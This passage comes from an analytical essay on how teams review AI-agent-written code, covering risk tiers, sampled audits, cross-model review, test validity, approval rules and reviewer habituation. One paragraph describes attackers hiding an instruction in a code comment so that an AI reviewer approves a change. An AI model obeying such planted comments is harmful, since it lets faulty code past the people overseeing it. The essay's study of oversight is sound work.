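Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but no time can fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets the figure as meaning 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70%.

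Meta could make a fairer comparison by also sending a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and counting the serious faults they find. It could do this without delaying most of its work.

### Harmless-looking changes

Risk tiers are only as good as the method that assigns them. Adams and colleagues illustrate how Meta's risk model is meant to work with an example in which it flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be more than 13 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident, so it would make sense to read flagged changes first. But the model would miss the other 40% of incident-causing changes.

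Some of these changes would look trivial. Suppose an agent cuts the reply timeout for all of a company's services from 30 seconds to five. The change is a single line in a shared settings file, far from any billing code, so a classifier might not require an approver. But the billing service would time out much more often while waiting for the payment provider, and would send many more customers a second refund.

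A team can test its lowest tier by having someone carefully read a random sample of the changes that merged unread. If 300 of them contain no serious fault, a standard rule of thumb puts the true fault rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

This assumes that the reader never misses a fault. A reader who catches only 40% of faults has in effect checked 120 changes, so the limit rises:

3 ÷ (300 × 0.40) = 2.5%

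Reading the sample would take 150 hours at half an hour per change. That is a lot for a small team but not for a company that merges thousands of changes a day. A small team could read fewer changes and accept a less precise answer.

### Whether a model can check its own work

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written, and 82% said people still reviewed most or all AI-written code. At least 29% must have reported both, so many respondents who reported AI review still had human review as well.

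CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if companies worry about agents that check their own work. The worry is still reasonable. Kerner also reports that 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. This catches the reviewer's false alarms, but not the faults it misses.

Using a fresh session for the review, as the Claude Code team does, removes one source of error. If the agent that wrote the refund code assumed that the payment provider always replies quickly, a new session doesn't start with that assumption. But it runs the same model, so it may well make the same assumption again. Voting has a similar limitation, because it can remove false alarms but can't reveal a fault that none of the agents found.

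paddo makes this criticism of the Claude Code team, whose AI reviewers are all Claude. Paddo has reviewers from other companies check code after Claude has reviewed it. In 51 such reviews in September and October 2026, the second model found at least one real bug in 45 and a serious one in 29. The serious bugs included a refund counted twice after the payment service Stripe was slow to respond, which two of the other models found separately. It is almost exactly the fault in the billing example.

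The numbers are rough, as paddo says. One large PR accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious bug, and some bugs came from code changed between the two reviews. Claude itself judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong. Most importantly, paddo didn't have Claude review the same changes a second time. That might also have found more bugs, so the logs can't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model.

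Other evidence does suggest that a model repeats its mistakes. In the earlier experiment with AI reviewers and planted faults, Claude declared one faulty function correct in all five of its reviews. In paddo's own tests, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one task, while a Google model passed them every time. On another task, no company's model succeeded. A model from a second company is therefore worth using for important changes, but it can still make the same mistakes as the first.

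### An AI reviewer can add to people's work

Even a good AI reviewer may not reduce how much people have to read. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied the introduction of GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. They compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not, over two years.

After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more PRs than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more review comments on each. The researchers think this happened because quick, predictable feedback encouraged people to submit more. PRs from human accounts rose sharply in the first month but later fell below those of the comparison group, while PRs from automated accounts kept rising.

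The AI reviewer sped up some of the work. At any given moment, a PR from a human account was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while a PR from an automated account was about 21% less likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it.

Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, for instance to update a software library, so the result may not apply to coding agents. Only 13 of the 119 accounts were AI agents, and they submitted 1.7% of all PRs. Agents' code may also have been submitted through human accounts, which the researchers couldn't detect. Maintainers chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected more PRs.

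The result is still a warning for teams that want a person to approve every change. If an AI reviewer makes changes easier to submit but people must decide on each one, the queue of changes waiting for them can get longer.

### Where control lay when nobody read all the code

The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied is a useful test of the third position, because its operator could not review the code. The operator approved or revised each plan before work began, decided what to release, and chose which lessons went into the rulebook that the agents reread at the start of every session.

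Ferris and Bonilla conclude that human control lay at the points where an agent's work became permanent or could do harm. These controls limit what a mistake in the code can affect, whereas a risk tier determines how closely someone examines the code. For example, an agent without access to patient data can't delete it, even if nobody has read the agent's changes.

The operator could also get second opinions on difficult decisions by having models from several companies answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. However, the agents that reviewed everyday changes were Claude models, like the one that wrote the code.

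Ferris and Bonilla compared the operator's checks with four published lists of security requirements and common weaknesses to see what the checks had missed. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). That is impressive for someone with no training in software, but it shows only that a check existed for each of those 69 items. These checks may have worked no better than the backup checks had.

### The argument for not reading code

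Monperrus offers no new data, so the argument depends on its premises. The best-supported premise is that people can't keep up with the amount of code agents write, which the figures from Meta and elsewhere confirm. But this is a reason to read less code, not to read none.

Monperrus also claims that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, because reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. The paper cited for this dates from 2015, long before coding agents. In the more recent experiment with silent defects, participants fixed only 39% of them, but a team that stopped reviewing would lose those fixes unless something else replaced them.

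The replacement would be AI review, and the evidence for it is mixed. Monperrus points to a benchmark in which agents fix more than 80% of reported bugs. But those agents start from a bug report, whereas a reviewer has to discover that something is wrong. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review?*, describes a March 2026 code review benchmark in which AI reviewers covered only about 40% of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

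*The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind its past incidents. All of these bugs had reached production, so anyone who reviewed them had missed them, and the estimate doesn't show that the other two thirds needed human judgement, as Vaughan concludes. An additional reviewer that caught a third of such bugs would be very useful, but a third is a low rate for the only reviewer.

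Monperrus then argues that human review now costs more than it is worth. In the earlier example, where 2% of changes were faulty and a reviewer caught 40% of the faults, a $25 review paid for itself if a fault would cost at least $3,125. Suppose an AI reviewer first removes three quarters of the faults, so that only 0.5% of changes are faulty when a person sees them. The break-even point rises fourfold:

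$25 ÷ (0.005 × 0.40) = $12,500

It would rise further if the remaining faults were harder to spot. So Monperrus is probably right about most page layouts, but a fault in payment code can easily cost more than $12,500.

Code review also spreads knowledge. Monperrus thinks agents can do this better by explaining each change on request, but acknowledges that teams would lose informal conversations and might need more pair programming and mentoring. The trial with the Python library Trio is another reason to doubt that agents would do better, because participants who relied on an assistant to write or fix their code learned little even though they could have asked it for explanations.

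### Whether tests capture what people want

Checking behaviour instead of code works only if the checks match what the company wants. Suppose the agent that writes the refund feature also writes a test called "retries a refund after a timeout". The test simulates a slow payment provider and passes when the billing service sends the request again, even though the retry refunds the customer a second time.

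Ferris and Bonilla cite research in which AI-written tests were less accurate and found fewer bugs when the model had been shown incorrect code. The same condition applies when an agent writes tests for its own faulty function.

A better check would compare the software's results with a record from outside the code. Every night, a program could compare the amount the payment provider has paid out with the amount that support staff approved. This would reveal a double refund whatever its cause, whereas a code reviewer would have to think of slow replies to catch one caused by them. In this case, checking behaviour has an advantage over reading the code.

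But somebody has to know that the two totals should match, so they must understand the business, if not the code. The check also finds the mistake only after the money has gone, unless the team runs it on a trial version with a deliberately slow provider. And some faults produce no such mismatch. A password in a log file does not change what the customer sees, and neither does a missing access rule until someone exploits it.

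AI reviewers also introduce a new danger, because an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment to make the AI approve the change. Monperrus admits that no defence fully solves this.

Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be responsible. The proposal is therefore a system of risk tiers, with a very large bottom tier of changes that need no human approval. Monperrus's practical disagreement with teams like Claude Code's is about which changes belong in that tier, and reviewing a random sample of unread changes could help settle it.

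### Senior approval and ownership

Some companies may respond to AI-related failures by adding an approver. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* obtained an internal Amazon email about a series of outages at the company. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes.

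Amazon told Fortune (2026) that there was no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's explanation that the one AI-related incident happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information. A manager may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, but that is a guess. Other companies shouldn't treat the rule as one Amazon has tried and found to work. If Amazon's account is right, the rule would not have prevented the incident, because there was no faulty AI-written code for a senior engineer to catch.

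Such a rule would also take up a lot of senior engineers' time. If ten engineers each submit 40 AI-assisted changes a month and a senior engineer spends 15 minutes on each change, the reviews take 100 hours a month, well over half a full-time job. The senior engineer would soon be as overloaded as any other reviewer. A second approver may add less than a team expects, since pairs in the automation-bias experiments made as many errors as individuals.

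Knowledge is a better basis than rank for choosing approvers. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. A junior engineer who maintains the billing service may know things about it that a senior engineer from another team doesn't, such as that it resends requests.

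Ownership also determines who deals with the consequences. The Claude Code team's principle is "You land it, you own it", and the team expects the author to watch a change after it merges. Responsibility is less clear elsewhere. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and software merges it. Only 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it.

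CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for review have to send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves. This gives people a reason to judge risk carefully, but it could also make them reluctant to report their own mistakes. No trial appears to have tested this policy.

### Rotation and streak audits

Even with good tiers, the same few people may end up approving most of the agents' important changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues propose three remedies but don't test them: rotating reviewers, having a second person check the work of anyone with a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates over time alongside later defects.

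Rotating reviewers would stop one person from seeing hundreds of similar changes from the same agent. It could also send the refund code to someone who has never worked on billing. Programmers at Microsoft reported that reviewers who knew the files gave deeper feedback. If enough people know the code, a team could limit this loss by rotating reviews only among them.

Long runs of approvals are a weak sign of carelessness when most changes are good. A careful reviewer who objects to 3% of changes still has a 40% chance of approving the next 30 in a row:

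0.97³⁰ = 0.40

An audit of everyone with such a run would therefore single out many careful people, especially those who review the most. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu and colleagues suggest that software could look for gradual changes in how a reviewer writes comments. They had some success at identifying habituation this way, but they couldn't confirm that the reviewers they identified had become careless, because they had no direct records of how closely people read.

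Seeded faults would test this more directly than the length of a streak or the style of the comments, and more quickly than waiting for later defects.
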